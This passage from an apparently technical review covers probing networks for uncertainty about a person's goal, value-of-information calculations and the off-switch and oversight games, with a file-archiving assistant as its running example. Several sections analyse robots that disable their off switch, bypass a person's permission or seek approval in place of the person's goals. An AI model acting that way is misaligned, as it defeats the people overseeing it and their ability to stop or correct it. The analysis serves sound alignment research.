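Limiting memory did not make the recurrent networks store posteriors. Kalburge and Lengyel shrank one network to five units, too few to hold the recent measurements needed to reconstruct the posterior. It still performed well, but it encoded uncertainty no better than a copycat with limited memory. During training, the posteriors became harder to recover from the recurrent networks, while the inputs became easier to recover.

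### The drift towards fixed confidence

Another result bears more directly on agents that act on a best guess. In some runs, the networks trained with only the two weakest levels of response and then faced stronger ones. In cue combination especially, the posterior was at first highly decodable, but as training went on the network lost information about its width. By the end, it behaved like a system that knows the centre of the posterior on every trial but always assumes the same spread. If the true variance on trial i is σᵢ² and there are N trials, the best fixed variance for such a system is

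σ̂² = N / Σ(1/σᵢ²).

This is the harmonic mean of the true variances, so confident trials pull it down more than doubtful trials push it up.

The training objective is a plausible explanation. Squared error is lowest when the network outputs the posterior's mean, so training doesn't directly reward it for representing the width. Similarly, an assistant trained only to name the likelier goal might come to assign "archive" a probability of about 90 per cent whenever it is the better guess, whether the evidence is one tag or ten. The drift also means that a good reading early in training may not hold for the finished agent.

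Kalburge and Lengyel largely agree with Orhan and Ma about near-optimal behaviour. They disagree about whether that behaviour shows that the network represents probabilities, and the copycat is convincing evidence that it does not. *Distinguishing probabilistic from non-probabilistic neural representations* reports the same pattern of decodable posteriors and uncompressed inputs in the first two tasks, but it uses a similar method and so adds little independent support. The negative result also comes only from small networks, none of which had to choose an action whose value depended on the width of the posterior. Kuo and colleagues found much closer matches to Bayes-optimal beliefs in agents whose memory learned by prediction, so the training objective may make a large difference.

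### Whether minimality asks too much

One objection is that there are good reasons for a general-purpose network to keep its inputs. A person who has tagged two files may later ask which one they tagged first, and an assistant that had kept only the number 0.995 from the session could not answer. Kalburge and Lengyel agree that destroying information may be unwise when an agent does not know what future tasks will require, and they introduced weak representations partly for this reason. They also apply minimality only to particular circuits, so the fact that photoreceptors preserve their input does not count against a compact code deeper in the brain.

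The objection is especially strong for transformers, which are built to look back at earlier inputs. Failure on the strong test is therefore weak evidence about whether a language model uses a posterior over goals. Success would not show that the model uses one either, because a network could compress the evidence into a perfect posterior and never use it to choose an action.

The weak test suits such networks better, but in some tasks it is too easy. The file example is one of them. Score each tagged file as +1 and each untagged file as −1, and let k be the total. The logarithm of the odds in favour of archiving is then

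ln(7/3) + k · ln 9.

This is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so a linear probe on a raw list of tags can compute it exactly. The copycat therefore passes, as it did in cue combination.

The test becomes harder if the person begins by saying whether a tag means "keep this" or "remove this", because the same tag then raises the odds of archiving in some sessions and lowers them in others. If s is +1 for "keep" and −1 for "remove", the log odds are ln(7/3) + s · k · ln 9, and no weighted sum of the separate inputs equals the product s · k. If a linear probe still recovers the posterior, the network has combined the opening message with the tags. An untrained network should serve as a further comparison, because random connections can sometimes make such combinations linearly readable too.

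### Doubt with different causes

A decodable posterior might also reflect something that merely accompanies uncertainty. *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pedestrian judging the speed of a car at night. The pedestrian's brain may represent uncertainty about the speed, or it may just represent darkness and have learned to discount its estimates in the dark. If only darkness varies in an experiment, a decoder will find the uncertainty either way.

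Lippl and colleagues propose a criterion they call source invariance. A representation of uncertainty should be the same whenever the degree of uncertainty is the same, whether the cause is rain, darkness or anything else. It should also be specific to one feature, so that uncertainty about a car's speed is distinguishable from uncertainty about its distance.

Uncertainty about a person's goal has several sources too. Three situations leave the file assistant at exactly 0.7:

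- The request was vague and the person has not opened any files.
- The evidence conflicts, because the person has tagged one file and left another untagged.
- The person is noisy. They have tagged two files, but the assistant knows that they tag at random whatever they want, so the tags leave the odds at 7 to 3.

An assistant that represents doubt about the goal should encode that doubt similarly in all three cases. A researcher could train a probe on sessions where only the vagueness of the request varies, then test it on clear requests followed by conflicting tags. If the network represents doubt about the goal, the probe's confidence reading should fall as the evidence conflicts. If it represents only vague wording, the reading will be high because the request was clear. To check that the probe responds only to doubt about the goal, the researcher could add doubt about something else,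 such as which files belong to the batch, and see whether the reading stays the same.

The network's whole state can and should differ across the three cases, because a good assistant has to track the source of its doubt as well as the amount. For example, another tag would be informative when the evidence conflicts but worthless when the person tags at random. Lippl and colleagues therefore treat source invariance as a matter of degree, which depends on whether a decoder can read the uncertainty more easily than its source and on how many sources the decoder works across.

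### Using the same doubt for new stakes

Source invariance does not show that a network treats its uncertainty as a probability. Lippl and colleagues observe that on a single task, almost any behaviour fits some probabilistic model. For example, someone who averages ten measurements of a car's speed may just be averaging, but the average is also the most probable speed under a standard assumption about measurement error. Their solution is probabilistic transfer, in which researchers use an agent's behaviour on one task to infer which probabilities it could be using, and then predict its behaviour on a second task.

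The prediction has to involve levels of uncertainty that the agent has not met in the second task. For example, a subject might learn to report the square of a quantity while they can see it clearly. If they later see it poorly, with a mean estimate of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the expected square is μ² + σ², but a subject who had learned only to square their best estimate would answer μ². An agent whose uncertainty never varies, such as a network that has drifted to a fixed-width posterior, cannot be tested this way, because a later step in its processing might add the same margin every time.

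In the file example, the second task could change the penalties for mistakes. At first, wrongly deleting a batch and wrongly archiving one carry the same penalty, so the assistant should delete whenever the probability of "archive" is below 0.5. The designers then make the penalty for wrongly deleting 20 times the penalty for wrongly archiving. They teach the assistant the new penalties only in sessions where the person states the goal explicitly. Finally, they return to sessions with only tags and give no further training.

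If p is the probability of "archive", then under the new losses deleting has an expected loss of 20p and archiving has an expected loss of 1 − p. The assistant should delete only if p is below 1/21, or about 0.048. p is 0.206 after one untagged file and 0.028 after two. An assistant that uses probabilities should delete after one untagged file under the old losses, but archive after one and delete after two under the new losses. An assistant that acts only on its best guess would delete after one file in both cases.

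This test can also show the agent's own confidence, which the probe could hide. With assumed tagging rates of 0.8 and 0.2, two untagged files would leave p at 0.127, and the assistant would need a third untagged file before deleting. If it waits for a third, a researcher can use those rates as a working estimate and check their predictions under different costs. One success would not rule out a learned rule of thumb such as "be more careful when deletion has a higher cost", but each further set of costs makes it harder for such a rule to match the predictions.

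In animals, separate experiments have so far supported the two criteria. Lippl and colleagues cite a study of monkeys' visual cortex in which the variability of neurons' responses reflected several sources of noise. The study did not test whether the monkeys used that information in their behaviour. Lippl and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people made nearly optimal choices when rewards were unequal and feedback was not immediate, which suggests that they were weighing probabilities.

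Building probabilities into a network does not establish that it represents uncertainty, either. Lippl and colleagues give the example of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data using an explicit probability distribution. The distribution may only serve to keep the compressed code orderly, and simpler methods can do this about as well. An assistant with a component labelled "posterior over goals" would have to pass the same tests as any other assistant.

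### What philosophers require of a belief

On one long-standing philosophical view, a state represents something if it carries information about it, as a thermometer does about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that probes fit this view because they measure what information the activations carry. By that standard, a network with a decodable posterior already represents the person's goal, and the copycat seems to as well.

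Other philosophers also require the system to use the information. Harding proposed such a standard in *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (2023). According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), the standard requires the activations to carry information about some property and the system to use that information to perform a particular task. Harding adds a criterion of misrepresentation, arguing that errors in a representation should help to explain failures.

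*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four requirements for a belief-like state in a language model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Coherence means the decoded beliefs should follow the rules of logic and probability and should not change when a sentence is merely reworded. Uniformity means the same decoding method should work across different subjects. The use requirement comes from the idea that beliefs guide action.

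Earlier work by Herrmann and Levinstein shows why accuracy alone is not enough. Other researchers had trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had detected a feature that coincided with truth in the original data. A goal probe that had learned to detect the word "archive" could fail in the same way if the person wrote "don't archive these".

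Most probes force the probabilities of "archive" and "delete" to add up to 1, so that sum is not evidence of coherence. A better check would be to train a separate probe for each goal and see whether the probabilities still add up to 1, or to reword the request without changing its meaning and see whether the probabilities change. Uniformity would require the probe to work on requests that don't involve files, such as whether a person wants a meeting cancelled or moved.

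Accuracy is easier to assess in the assistance setting than in ordinary language models. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to test whether beliefs are true rather than whether they are reasonable, because it is usually hard to work out what a model trained on much of the internet ought to believe. They accept that reasonableness may be the better test for models trained on specially constructed data. When simulated people's tagging rates are known, a researcher can calculate the ideal posterior and compare the network's reading with it. This comparison matters because a network that reasonably assigns 0.955 to one goal will still favour the wrong goal in 4.5 per cent of such sessions.

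Harding defines use relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* favors a general theory of representation without that feature, but it is helpful here. A network might use its posterior to predict which file the person will tag next but ignore it when deciding whether to delete the batch. The posterior would then meet the standard for the first task but not the second.

The misrepresentation criterion is harder to apply. Suppose a person who wants their files deleted tags two of them "keep" by mistake. The probe reads 0.995 for "archive", and the assistant wrongly archives the batch. The misreading seems to explain the error, but the tags could have caused the misreading and the error separately. For example, the assistant might archive any batch with more tagged than untagged files, without using the posterior. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to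 change the posterior without changing the tags, which requires an activation intervention.

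## When uncertainty about goals changes the best action

Changing the posterior over goals inside a network can reveal how the agent makes choices only if the posterior should affect those choices, and in many decisions it should not. A file assistant that archives the batch both when its posterior is 0.7 and when it is 0.995 may be ignoring its uncertainty, or it may have weighed the uncertainty and found archiving better both times. To tell which, a researcher first has to work out when uncertainty about the goal changes the best action.

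Let b(θ) be the probability that the agent gives to goal θ, and let U(a, θ) be the value of action a if θ is the true goal. The best action under the posterior, written a*(b), is the one that maximises

Σ b(θ) U(a, θ), summed over the goals θ.

Let θ̂ be the most likely goal. The uncertainty is relevant to a decision if, ties aside, a*(b) differs from the best action for an agent certain that the goal is θ̂. An actual agent uses its uncertainty if it acts differently under two posteriors with the same most likely goal.

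Both definitions depend on the payoffs as well as the probabilities. For example, when the probability of "archive" is 0.206, the assistant's uncertainty is decision-relevant if wrongly deleting is 20 times as bad as wrongly archiving, but not if the two mistakes are equally bad.

### The value of finding out

Suppose the assistant could learn the person's goal for certain before acting. The amount it would expect to gain is the expected value of perfect information:

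EVPI(b) = Σ b(θ) maxₐ U(a, θ) − maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(a, θ).

In the first term, the agent learns the goal and then picks the best action for it. In the second, it has to pick a single action to cover all the goals. The difference is never negative, because an agent that learns the goal can still pick that single action.

Before the person has opened any files, the probability of "archive" is 0.7. We can compare two sets of rewards for the assistant at this point. With equal stakes, the right action gives a reward of 10 and the wrong one gives 0. With safe archiving, wrongly archiving still gives a reward of 9, perhaps because the person can easily delete the batch later.

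| Payoffs | Action | Person wants "archive" | Person wants "delete" | Expected payoff at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes | Archive | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Equal stakes | Delete | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Safe archiving | Archive | 10 | 9 | 9.7 |
| Safe archiving | Delete | 0 | 10 | 3 |

An assistant that knew the goal would earn 10 in every case, so perfect information is worth 3 with equal stakes and 0.3 with safe archiving. If asking the person subtracts 1 and always brings a true answer, asking leaves 9. Without asking, the assistant would expect 7 with equal stakes and 9.7 with safe archiving. It should therefore ask in the first case and archive without asking in the second, even though its posterior is the same in both.

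Entropy, the usual measure of how uncertain a probability distribution is, cannot make this distinction. For two goals with probabilities p and 1 − p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0.88 bits at 0.7 whatever the payoffs are. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, argued in 1966 that no theory built on probabilities alone could measure how much an uncertainty matters to a decision-maker, because it leaves out the consequences.

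Entropy and the value of information can move in opposite directions. When archiving is safe, it is the better choice for p above 1/11, and information is then worth 1 − p. At p = 0.5, entropy is at its maximum of 1 bit and information is worth 0.5. At p = 1/11, entropy has fallen to 0.44 bits, but information is worth 0.91, its maximum in this case. If asking lowers utility by 1, the assistant should therefore never ask when archiving is safe. With equal stakes, information is worth ten times the smaller of the two probabilities, so the assistant should ask whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.9. One "keep" tag raises p to 0.955, so the assistant should then stop asking.

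Entropy also includes distinctions that do not affect the decision. Suppose half of the people who want their files archived would like them sorted by date and half by name, but the assistant cannot sort files. Treating these as separate goals raises the entropy from 0.88 to 1.58 bits but does not change the value of information.

The same reasoning covers partial information. Suppose the assistant can wait to see what the person does with one more file. With equal stakes, the person tags it with probability 0.66, and archiving then has an expected payoff of 9.55. If the person doesn't tag it, deleting has an expected payoff of 7.94. The weighted average is 9, so seeing the file is worth 2. With safe archiving, the assistant should archive whether or not the person tags the file, so seeing it is worth nothing. Yet it lowers the expected entropy by 0.46 bits, the same amount as with equal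 stakes. Evidence that is worthless alone can still have value as part of a longer series. With safe archiving, seeing two more files would be worth 0.17, because the assistant would delete the batch if the person left both untagged.

### When an uncertain agent acts like a certain one

Uncertainty about goals has much less effect on the best action if the agent can't learn more about its goal. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe it as well known that such an agent can replace its distribution over reward functions with the average reward function and behave exactly as before.

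The proof takes a few lines. Let τ be a trajectory, meaning a full sequence of states and actions, and let P(τ | π) be its probability when the agent follows policy π. Suppose the goal has no effect on how the world evolves or on anything the agent observes. P(τ | π) is then the same for every goal, and the sums can change places:

Σ_θ b(θ) Σ_τ P(τ | π) Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ) = Σ_τ P(τ | π) Σₜ γᵗ R̄(sₜ, aₜ),

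where R̄(s, a) = Σ b(θ) R(s, a; θ) is the average reward. The left side is the score that the uncertain agent expects. The right side is the score of an agent that is certain its reward is R̄. Because the two scores agree for every policy, the same policies are best for both agents.

For example, in the safe-archiving case without the option to ask, an assistant that assigns probability 0.7 to "archive" will act just like one that is certain archiving is worth 9.7 and deleting is worth 3, so nobody could tell them apart by watching what they do with the batch.

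The equivalence can fail even if the agent never learns anything, as long as the goal affects what happens. Suppose that, with equal stakes, the assistant can hand the batch over to the person, who always does what they want with it. Handing over is worth 10. An agent that worked with averages would see a 0.7 chance that the batch is archived, which is worth 7 on average, and a 0.3 chance that it is deleted, which is worth 3. It would value handing over at 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8, so it would archive the batch itself for 7. It wrongly treats the outcome and the goal as unrelated, when the person archives the batch only if they want it archived.

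### Best guess, average, spread and future learning

An agent can therefore use a posterior over goals to very different degrees. Adding a third option to both sets of payoffs shows the differences. The assistant can now put the batch on hold, which yields 8 whatever the person wants. Asking still reduces the payoff by 1.

An agent that uses only its best guess about the goal acts as if that guess were certain. It never puts the batch on hold, because 10 is more than 8.

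An agent that uses the average compares the expected payoffs of the actions. With equal stakes at 0.7, it puts the batch on hold, because holding has an expected payoff of 8 and archiving has 7. At 0.955 it archives. Its choice depends on its uncertainty, but it never asks a question, because it doesn't consider how an answer could improve its later choice. Both agents are certainty-equivalent, meaning that they act on a single summary of the posterior.

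Other agents respond to the spread of the posterior. A simple rule is to ask whenever the entropy exceeds 0.5 bits. This produces cautious behaviour but ignores what is at stake, so the assistant asks questions whose answers cannot help it. An agent that plans for future learning works out what it would do after each possible answer and checks whether the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking.

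| What the agent uses | Equal stakes, p = 0.7 | Equal stakes, p = 0.955 | Safe archiving, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | Archive | Archive | Archive |
| Average payoff | Hold | Archive | Archive |
| Spread, by an entropy rule | Ask | Archive | Ask |
| Expected future learning | Ask | Archive | Archive |

Only the last agent gets the highest expected payoff in all three columns. No single column distinguishes all four agents, so a behavioural test has to vary both the posterior and the payoffs.

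Planning for future learning takes a lot of computation, so engineers often approximate it. Lazarski and Fisac have the robot plan as though it will know the goal after the current step. They call this assumption optimistic in general, but prove that it is exact for a class of games in which the person's next move reveals the goal. Outside that class, it can make the robot cautious without helping it learn the goal. With equal stakes, an assistant that used this shortcut would expect a reward of 10 after any delay, minus a penalty for the delay. It would rate a silent pause with a penalty of 0.5 at 9.5, and a question with a penalty of 1 at 9. It would choose the pause, learn nothing, and face the same choice again.

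### The off-switch game

The off-switch game applies the same calculation to an agent's willingness to let a person stop it. A robot has a plan whose value to the person is U. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can carry out the plan at once, which includes disabling its off switch; switch itself off, which has value 0; or announce the plan and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

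Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the robot defers by leaving its switch alone, a person who judges perfectly will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot gains 3 on average by deferring. If it were certain that the plan was worth 4, acting and deferring would both be worth 4, and it would have no reason to defer.

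In general, the advantage of deferring to a perfect judge over the better of the other two options is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is the expected value of perfect information for someone choosing between the plan and nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both U > 0 and U < 0. A small doubt is enough. If the robot is 99.9 per cent sure that the plan is worth +10 rather than −10, deferring still has an advantage of 0.01.

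The robot must also believe that the person's decision depends on U. If it believes instead that the person interrupts at random, letting plans through half the time regardless of their value, then waiting is worth only half of 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that for a robot with this belief, waiting is never better than the better of its other two options. The averaging assistant made the same error when it valued handing over the batch at 5.8.

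In this game, the advantage of deferring also depends on the spread of the robot's posterior. Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with a mean of 4, so that acting at once has an expected value of 4 whatever the standard deviation. If the person judges perfectly, the advantage of deferring is 0.02 when the standard deviation is 2, 0.33 when it is 4 and 2.30 when it is 10. A robot that kept only the mean could not distinguish these cases.

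### People who make mistakes

People do not judge perfectly. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, the value of deferring becomes

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 10 × e = 7 − 10e.

Deferring stops being better than acting when 7 − 10e = 4, at e = 0.3, which is also the probability that the robot's plan is bad. When the two possible values are equal and opposite, as here, the robot should defer exactly when the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. As the robot learns more, the person must be more reliable for deferring to be the better choice. Once the robot is 95.5 per cent sure that the plan is good, it should defer only to someone who errs less than 4.5 per cent of the time.

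Higher stakes again reduce how accurate a person must be for deferring to be the better choice. If a bad plan is worth −20 and the probabilities are still 0.7 and 0.3, acting is worth 1 and deferring is worth 7 − 13e, where e is the person's error rate. The robot should then defer to anyone who errs less than about 46 per cent of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler can't judge well when the car should stop.

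They also analyse a person whose errors depend on what is at stake. The person lets a plan worth U proceed with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means worse judgement. With β = 5, for instance, the person would wrongly stop a plan worth 10 about 12 per cent of the time and a plan worth 1 about 45 per cent of the time. If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

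Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π′, the slope of π, measures how strongly the person's approval responds to the plan's value, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the person's sensitivity to what is good for them. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the person overruled it just as often but at random. Deferring is best when the first term is larger.

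*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the model as a standard game of incomplete information, in which nature first draws the plan's value from a known distribution. In this version, an irrational person minimises their own utility. With only two choices, such a person always picks the wrong one, so if a proportion e of people are irrational, the result is again 7 − 10e. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this definition of irrationality counterintuitive. They also object that the robot in the 2017 version never learns the person's preferences.

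In their own version, the person first sends the robot a set of comparisons. If the task is to improve a risotto, the person might say that they prefer 6.5 units of butter to 3.5. The robot uses the comparisons to compute a posterior over the person's taste and then considers a new recipe. It can serve the new recipe, keep to the old one or let the person choose. The person's choices include random noise, so they sometimes pick the recipe they like less, particularly if the two are close. The results depend on whether the robot is uncertain and whether the person is noisy:

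| | Person always chooses correctly | Person sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is certain of the person's utility | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is never best |
| Robot is uncertain | Deferring is always best | Deferring is best if the expected gain outweighs the errors |

Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deferring to a fallible person, but it isn't sufficient. If sending messages also carries a penalty, a robot that is certain about the goal should never defer, even to a perfect judge, because it would incur the penalty for an answer it already has.

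Benavoli and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations. In each, a robot received 30 noisy comparisons and worked out its best decision using four ways of estimating the person's utility. When it kept only the most likely utility function, the robot never deferred. With the other three methods, which kept some measure of uncertainty, it sometimes did. The differences between these three were fairly small, so a rough posterior was almost as good as an accurate one for this purpose.

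Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models, such as ordinary neural networks, that give no measure of uncertainty. The simulations support this for robots that feed a learned utility estimate into a separate decision rule. They provide less evidence about agents controlled end to end by a network, because the network's activations may encode the spread of a posterior even if it outputs a single action.

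A person can also seem more error-prone than they are. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider someone who has to choose between options that they cannot compare. They may pick at random and reverse the choice next time, which looks to the robot like poor judgement. Human feedback for language models often forces such choices by requiring raters to prefer one of two responses. An assistant that read these reversals as mistakes would set e too high, and might stop deferring on questions where the person's judgement is good. Allowing raters to answer "I can't compare these" would remove this error.

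### What each side knows

So far the person has known everything relevant about the plan, though they could still misjudge it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and shows that a robot may then do better by sometimes bypassing even a perfectly rational person.

In their example, a person wants help deleting some files. Their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only they know which. The assistant obtains code for the job that works on one version or the other, also with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it pays 0:

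| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks for permission. A person with version 1.0 would get an average payoff of −1, so they refuse. A person with version 2.0 would get an average of +2, so they agree. Half of all people have version 2.0, so the expected payoff is 1. The assistant can do better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. Legacy code gives an average payoff of 1. With modern code, people on version 1.0 refuse and people on version 2.0 gain 5, for an average of 2.5. The overall expected payoff is 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well.

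Bypassing the person is harmless here because legacy code can do little damage, while modern code can crash the computer. A person who knows the policy can also infer from being asked that the code is modern.

Some of the general results are reassuring. If the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't, always deferring is among the best policies. That was the situation in the original game. If the person knows nothing that the assistant doesn't, the assistant never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the best assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues show this with three equally likely operating systems, versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two equally likely kinds of code:

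| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of their version number, the best assistant always asks, and the expected payoff is 1. If the person can see the whole number, the best assistant runs code A without asking and asks only about code B. This raises the expected payoff to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant always asked. The extra digit lets the person stop code B only on version 1.0, where it does serious harm, but they need to know that the code is B. Under this policy, they can infer that from being asked.

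In the first example, if the assistant could tell the person which kind of code it has, the person would know both the version and the code and would run the code only where it works. The expected payoff would be 2, and the assistant could safely leave every decision to them. But limited communication may not help. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding a single possible message changes the assistant's best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

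These results assume that feedback is free, that the person and the assistant interact only once, and that the person is rational. The effects persist when the person is slightly less rational and ignores what the assistant's request implies.

In these examples, the assistant and the person both know what the person wants, and the only unknowns are the version number and the type of code. The assistant still has good reason to defer in some cases, because the person knows a fact that it doesn't. The formulas for the value of information apply equally to facts and goals, so an agent can have good reason to defer even when it is certain about the objective.

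### Asking someone who may not be looking

Real assistants make many decisions in a row, and the people who supervise them can't examine every request. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to this setting. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person can intervene only if the agent asks and the person is overseeing. Otherwise, the agent's proposed action goes ahead.

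An inattentive supervisor lowers the value of asking. The earlier plan is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 otherwise, so acting without asking is worth 4 on average. If the supervisor judges perfectly but looks at a request only with probability v, and the agent carries out the plan when the supervisor doesn't look, asking is worth 7v + 4(1 − v) = 4 + 3v, minus any penalty for asking. If the penalty is 1, the agent should ask only when v is above one third.

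Overman and Bayati prove that if designers set the costs and penalties in a certain way, the agent can never gain by acting more independently when doing so makes the person worse off. They also tested learning in a grid world, using an agent whose fixed policy would lead it through lava. They gave the agent the option to ask and paired it with a simulated person who could only pick at random among moves that avoided the lava. Near the lava, the agent learned to ask and the person learned to oversee, but elsewhere they mostly did neither. They reached the goal without entering the lava.

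Penalties trained the agent to ask where asking was worthwhile. It was not asking to find out what it should aim for, because the simulated person did not know the task's goal. Training on penalties can therefore produce well-timed deference without a posterior over goals.

### When going ahead is the right choice

An agent may also do better to delay asking when evidence will arrive anyway. With equal stakes and a 0.7 probability of "archive", the file assistant's expected payoff from asking at once is 9. Suppose it can instead wait, without penalty, until the person has dealt with one more file. If the person tags the file, the assistant archives the batch. If they don't, the probability of "archive" falls to 0.206, information is worth about 2, and the assistant asks. This plan has an expected payoff of 9.36. An observer who saw only the first step would see that the assistant had 0.88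 bits of uncertainty and didn't ask, even though the answer was worth three times the penalty for asking.

Other sources of information can also weaken deference, though this effect is less welcome. Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to learn about the objective, but not necessarily from the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that, in their game, the person's use of the switch is the robot's only source of information about the objective. Suppose the person errs 10 per cent of the time, so that deferring is worth 6. The robot would earn 7 if it could disable the switch, read a document that settles what the person wants, and then decide for itself.

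Designers cannot solve this just by making the agent more uncertain. In a version of the game where the robot also receives a noisy signal of the person's preference, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. More uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. In the file example, an assistant that acted on a probability of 0.7 when its evidence justified 0.955 would give up 1 unit of value for an answer worth 0.45.

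The value of information is not enough to make an agent stop on command when it calculates that carrying on is better. In their second 2025 paper, Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other consideration. Such an agent would obey the instruction whether or not it had any doubt about its goals.

An agent that is genuinely uncertain about its objective may therefore be right not to ask or defer. It may be unsure which goal is correct but sure which action is best, as in the safe-archiving case, or the answer may not be useful enough to justify asking. The person may also be too likely to make a mistake or too unlikely to check. Failing to ask is evidence against such uncertainty only when asking would have been worthwhile given the agent's own probabilities.

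## Uncertainty about a person's goal and uncertainty about one's own objective

Asking at the right moments is not conclusive evidence of objective uncertainty either, because an agent may want the answer for its own purposes, as a fraudster does when finding out what a victim wants. According to *The Value Learning Problem*, a superintelligent system would have to learn in detail what people value "and be motivated by this knowledge". A probe for the person's goal detects only the knowledge, which an agent can have without the motivation.

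The difference lies in how the agent values outcomes. Let an outcome o be a full account of what happens, including what becomes of the files and how the person reacts, but leaving out what the person wanted. If the agent's own ranking of outcomes depends on the person's goal, it chooses the action a that maximises

Σ b(θ) P(o | a, θ) u(o, θ), summed over goals and outcomes.

If the agent has a fixed aim and tracks the goal only to predict the person, it maximises

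Σ b(θ) P(o | a, θ) v(o).

Both formulas include the posterior b(θ), but when the agent's aim is fixed, the person's goal affects only how likely each outcome is, not its value v(o). If this agent were told exactly what each action would lead to, it would no longer need the posterior, whereas an agent that ranks outcomes by u(o, θ) would still be uncertain which one to prefer.

### An assistant that wants only approval

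Two hypothetical file assistants have different objectives. The helper gains 10 if the batch of files ends up as the person wants and 0 if it doesn't. The approval-seeker gains 10 if the person approves of the result and 0 if they don't, whatever happens to the files. Normally people check the result and approve exactly when they get what they wanted.

Under those conditions the two assistants behave the same way. Both ask when the probability of "archive" is 0.7, and after one "keep" tag both archive without asking. The approval-seeker would also pass the test with changed penalties if people are 20 times as angry about a wrong deletion as about a wrong archiving.

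The approval-seeker is not certainty-equivalent, because it uses the whole posterior and plans for what it might learn. If a researcher could edit the activations of either the approval-seeker or the helper to lower the posterior from 0.955 to 0.028, that agent would switch from archiving to deleting. So even proof that the posterior controls an agent's choices would not show that the agent is uncertain about its own objective.

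This possibility matters for chatbots because developers commonly train them on people's ratings. Lazarski and Fisac call human approval an imperfect proxy that tends to neglect the later effects of individual decisions. As long as people approve of exactly what serves their goals, the helper and the approval-seeker earn the same score, so training doesn't favour either. When people's approval doesn't match what serves their goals, training on ratings favours the approval-seeker, while training on the person's true reward favours the helper. Researchers can train on true reward when they use simulated people whose goals they set.

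However, the training signal doesn't settle what an agent ends up aiming for. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* grants that a system can know what "helpfulness" means without being motivated by it, but argues that current AIs have to understand such concepts very early in their development, which makes the concepts more likely to shape their motivations. If that is right, an agent that has a posterior over goals from pretraining may be somewhat more likely to become a helper, though nobody has measured by how much.

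### Tests that separate the two

The formulas suggest how to tell the assistants apart. Suppose the person's goal has no effect on which outcomes follow from an action, so that P(o | a, θ) is the same for every θ. The probabilities b(θ) add up to 1, and the approval-seeker's score reduces to

Σ P(o | a) v(o).

The posterior no longer appears in this score, but it remains in the helper's score because u(o, θ) still depends on the goal. A researcher can therefore hold the person's reactions fixed, change the evidence about their goal, and see whether the agent's choice changes.

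One way to hold the reactions fixed is to use a very polite person, who thanks the assistant 80 per cent of the time whatever it does with the files. The assistant knows this. Archiving and deleting are then each worth 8 to the approval-seeker, and asking first would leave it with 7, so it doesn't ask. The tags give it no reason to choose one action over the other. The helper still asks at 0.7, archives after one tag and deletes after two untagged files.

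The researcher can also prevent the person from finding out what happened. Suppose the person answers questions about the batch but will learn its fate only with probability v, and can approve only if they learn it. At 0.7, archiving is worth 7v to the approval-seeker and knowing the goal is worth 10v. The answer is worth the difference, 3v, so the approval-seeker asks only if v is above one third, while the helper asks at every value of v.

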